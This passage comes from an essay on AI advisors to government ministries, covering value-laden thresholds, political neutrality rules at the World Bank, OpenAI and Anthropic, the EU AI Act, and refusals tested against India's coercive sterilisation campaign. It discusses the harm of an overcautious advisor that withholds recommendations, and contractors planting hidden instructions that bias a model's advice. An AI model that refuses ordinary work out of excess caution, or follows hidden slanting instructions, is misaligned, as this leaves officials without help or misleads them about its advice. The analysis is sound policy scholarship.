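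Wording has a similar effect. "Option 1 lifts two people out of poverty" and "Option 1 gives the poorest person nothing" are both true, and a minister's choice may depend on which one they read. Even predictions with no opinion attached can change what people choose, as happened in the experiment on housing for homeless people.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that values enter even when a scientist only decides whether a hypothesis is true. No evidence is conclusive, so she has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the well in A's village is contaminated. An advisor that wants to minimise expected harm should call the well safe only if:

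p < c / (c + h)

Here p is the chance of contamination, c is the harm from closing a clean well, and h is the harm from leaving a contaminated one open. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50% and the advisor should call the well safe. If leaving a contaminated well open is nine times as harmful as closing a clean one, the threshold is 10% and the advisor should warn people not to drink.

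The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that the scientist can report the 20% and let others decide what to do. That is good advice when a minister has to decide about a single well. But the 20% itself depends on earlier decisions, such as which water samples to discard, and an advisor may make thousands of these before it produces a forecast, too many to refer to the minister.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher, offers a better limit. She thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must never count as evidence themselves. The danger to children is a good reason to demand more tests before calling the well safe, but the minister's wish to open it before an election isn't evidence that it is clean. An advisor can follow this rule and also report which thresholds of evidence would change its ranking.

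A minister may object, more practically, that she asked for an answer and got a list of options. Four options scored on five measures under three forecasts give 60 numbers, and she may have ten minutes to read them. If she doesn't have time to weigh them, an aide will choose for her, or she will take the first option listed. A single recommendation, with the values behind it stated in the same sentence, might leave her with more control.

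This is a good argument for naming one option when the minister, or a parliament she answers to, has already set the priority. It is a weaker argument for letting the advisor fill in a missing priority, since the advisor can ask her in a few seconds whether the poorest person or the headcount matters more. Edenhofer and Kowarsch add that a government which has seen several workable routes can't claim that science left it no choice. That is a reason not to give a single answer by default, because a minister who wants that excuse will prefer one.

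### Rules that already exist

Since the World Bank was founded, its Articles of Agreement have prohibited it from interfering in a member country's political affairs or letting a government's political character influence its decisions. According to the Articles, "Only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions".

An advisor under this rule could not cite votes as a reason to recommend the fuel subsidy, but it could count the economic damage from a riot. It is hard to decide what counts as economic. The Bank long treated corruption as too political to discuss, then took it up in the 1990s because of its effect on development. In 2023 the Bank halted new public lending to Uganda after the country passed a harsh law against homosexuality. Critics and supporters disagreed about whether this protected people from discrimination in the Bank's projects or interfered in politics.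 The rule limits the reasons the Bank can give, but it doesn't make the Bank's decisions neutral.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to present the relevant context on moral questions without taking a stance. A model asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy should give the case for and against, and explain that the decision depends partly on society's values. But models should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

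OpenAI's guidance comes close to conditional advice. However, OpenAI tells models to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, without specifying whose acceptance counts. An idea about land that most Malawian villagers accept but few economists write about could get very little attention.

OpenAI also lets customers change this default neutrality. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A contractor could therefore sell a ministry an advisor with a hidden preference for markets or for public spending. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override objectivity, and that OpenAI will not use hidden instructions to compromise it in products such as ChatGPT. A ministry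 that buys from a contractor should ask to see the instructions the contractor gave the model.

The same article states that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that its models should not pursue this goal on their own. If the models followed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everybody. Under this principle, a minister can still choose welfare as her objective, but a model should not secretly maximise it against her wishes.

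OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, and some small edits, but no change to the rule on objectivity. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a ministry should treat it as a statement of intent and test the models itself.

Anthropic has a similar rule in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to be even-handed and give balanced information on political questions. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions. Customers can adjust some of these defaults too. Neither company's rule would settle whether the minister's wish for urban support belongs on the list of measures.

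European Union law regulates a different part of the process. Nowak explains that the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance. The Act requires effective human oversight of such systems. A charity that uses the same software for its own aid falls outside this provision unless it acts for a public authority.

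These duties were to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as this one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

The provision covers a system that decides whether an applicant qualifies for a payment, but not one that persuades the ministry to abolish the payment. The distinction is understandable, because a person who loses her benefit needs someone to appeal to, while voters can respond to a budget. But a bad budget can harm far more people than a bad eligibility decision. The Act also gives little protection to applicants in Malawi, since it mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU.

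### Advice to refuse whoever asks

India's sterilisation campaign shows why an AI advisor needs a firmer limit than neutrality for some requests. In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. It also pushed states to sterilise far more people, partly on the grounds that population growth was keeping India poor. In the year to March 1977, officials recorded about 8.3 million sterilisations, nearly twice the target.

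Many of the people sterilised during India's emergency had little choice. Teachers and other public employees could lose pay if they missed their sterilisation quotas. Some officials withheld ration cards, licences or other benefits from people who refused, and police rounded men up in several places. The Shah Commission, which the next government appointed to investigate abuses during the emergency, recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations. Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, had visited in late 1976 and praised the government's commitment to family planning, even though the Bank's rules bar it from politics.

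A poverty measure can make preventing births look like good policy. Take a family of four that lives on $12.00 a day, or $3.00 each, and is not poor. If they have another child and their income stays the same, each has $2.40 and all five are poor. An advisor that minimises the number of poor people would record preventing that birth as keeping five people out of poverty, although nobody's income rose. It might recommend sterilisation over cash because an operation is cheaper than years of payments.

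Three tests help to show what was wrong:

- Consent: could people refuse without losing something they were already owed? A man who signs a form to keep his ration card has not freely agreed.
- Rights: does the plan take away something that no government may trade for a better total? Control over one's own body is on nearly every list of basic rights.
- Reversibility: can the person who suffers from a mistake recover what he lost? Cash that goes to the wrong household can go to the right one next month. A poor labourer sterilised in 1976 had little hope of an operation to reverse it if his children died.

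None of these tests works well alone. Nobody consents individually to a tax, and people disagree about which rights are absolute. A vaccination can't be undone, but that is hardly a reason to withhold it from someone who wants it. The case for refusal is strongest when a plan fails all three tests, as forced sterilisation and the deliberate starvation of a rebellious district do. The fuel subsidy doesn't fail all three, so an advisor should criticise it and then help if an elected government still wants it.

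The dam is a harder case. An advisor should refuse to plan a version that floods half of A's land without payment, because it takes away her subsistence, she hasn't agreed to it, and the flooded land can't be farmed. If C and D pay A enough to restore her subsistence, the harm is largely repairable, and courts and voters should settle the remaining dispute about whether a government may take her land at all.

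An advisor must refuse to help a coercive campaign at the lowest level of permission as well as the highest, because it could help without recommending anything, just by calculating how many operations each district should perform. But a historian or a court might need similar figures to investigate what happened, so the advisor should still discuss the subject. This distinction is consistent with OpenAI's rules, under which avoiding a controversial topic counts as a form of agenda.

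The advisor can also offer alternatives to coercion. Sen compares China, which limited births by force, with the Indian state of Kerala, which relied on schooling, health care and voluntary family planning. Between 1979 and 1991, births per woman fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala. This is good evidence that coercion wasn't necessary for births to fall, though it doesn't prove that schooling alone caused the fall in Kerala, which differed from China in many ways.

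Refusals by a foreign developer raise the problem of authority again, because a ministry can't vote the developer out. The best defence of these refusals is that declining to help with a plan is different from governing. The ministry can still look for other help, and its citizens can see what the developer refuses if the rules are public. Anthropic adds in its constitution that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom refused, and that AI could remove that check. But the developer decides more of the policy as its list of refusals grows, so the list should be short and rest as far as possible on treaties the country has ratified.

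### When silence costs lives

An AI advisor can also do harm by being too cautious. If it would only list considerations, a ministry might miss its budget deadline and leave $1 million for malaria medicine unspent. By GiveWell's rough estimate, that would lead to about 200 preventable child deaths. Nobody would blame the advisor for them, so its developer has a stronger incentive to prevent harmful recommendations than to prevent harm from withholding a recommendation.

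OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. That may be sensible for a chatbot that knows little about the person asking, but when a policy advisor defaults to inaction, last year's budget usually stays in place. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because a child malnourished this year may never fully recover.

This argument supports speaking plainly about effects and naming an option when the competing views agree on it. It doesn't support India's sterilisation quotas, even though the officials behind them also believed that delay would cost lives. They were confident that India couldn't escape mass poverty without drastic birth control. The country's population has since more than doubled, and the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen sharply. Fewer births might have reduced poverty faster, but the disaster that seemed to justify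 force didn't happen. A forecast that lives depend on a plan needs much stronger evidence when the plan would irreversibly harm people who haven't agreed to it than when the plan is an ordinary budget.

A government can settle which values should guide its emergency aid before an emergency happens. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme has used satellite readings of vegetation to decide when to pay extra cash to families in drought-prone counties. Officials chose the trigger in advance, so nobody had to debate welfare weights during a drought. A false alarm costs money that other people could have used, but it doesn't take food from anyone already receiving help. Under such a rule, an AI system could reasonably make the extra payments itself, but a person would still have to approve any decision to stop them.
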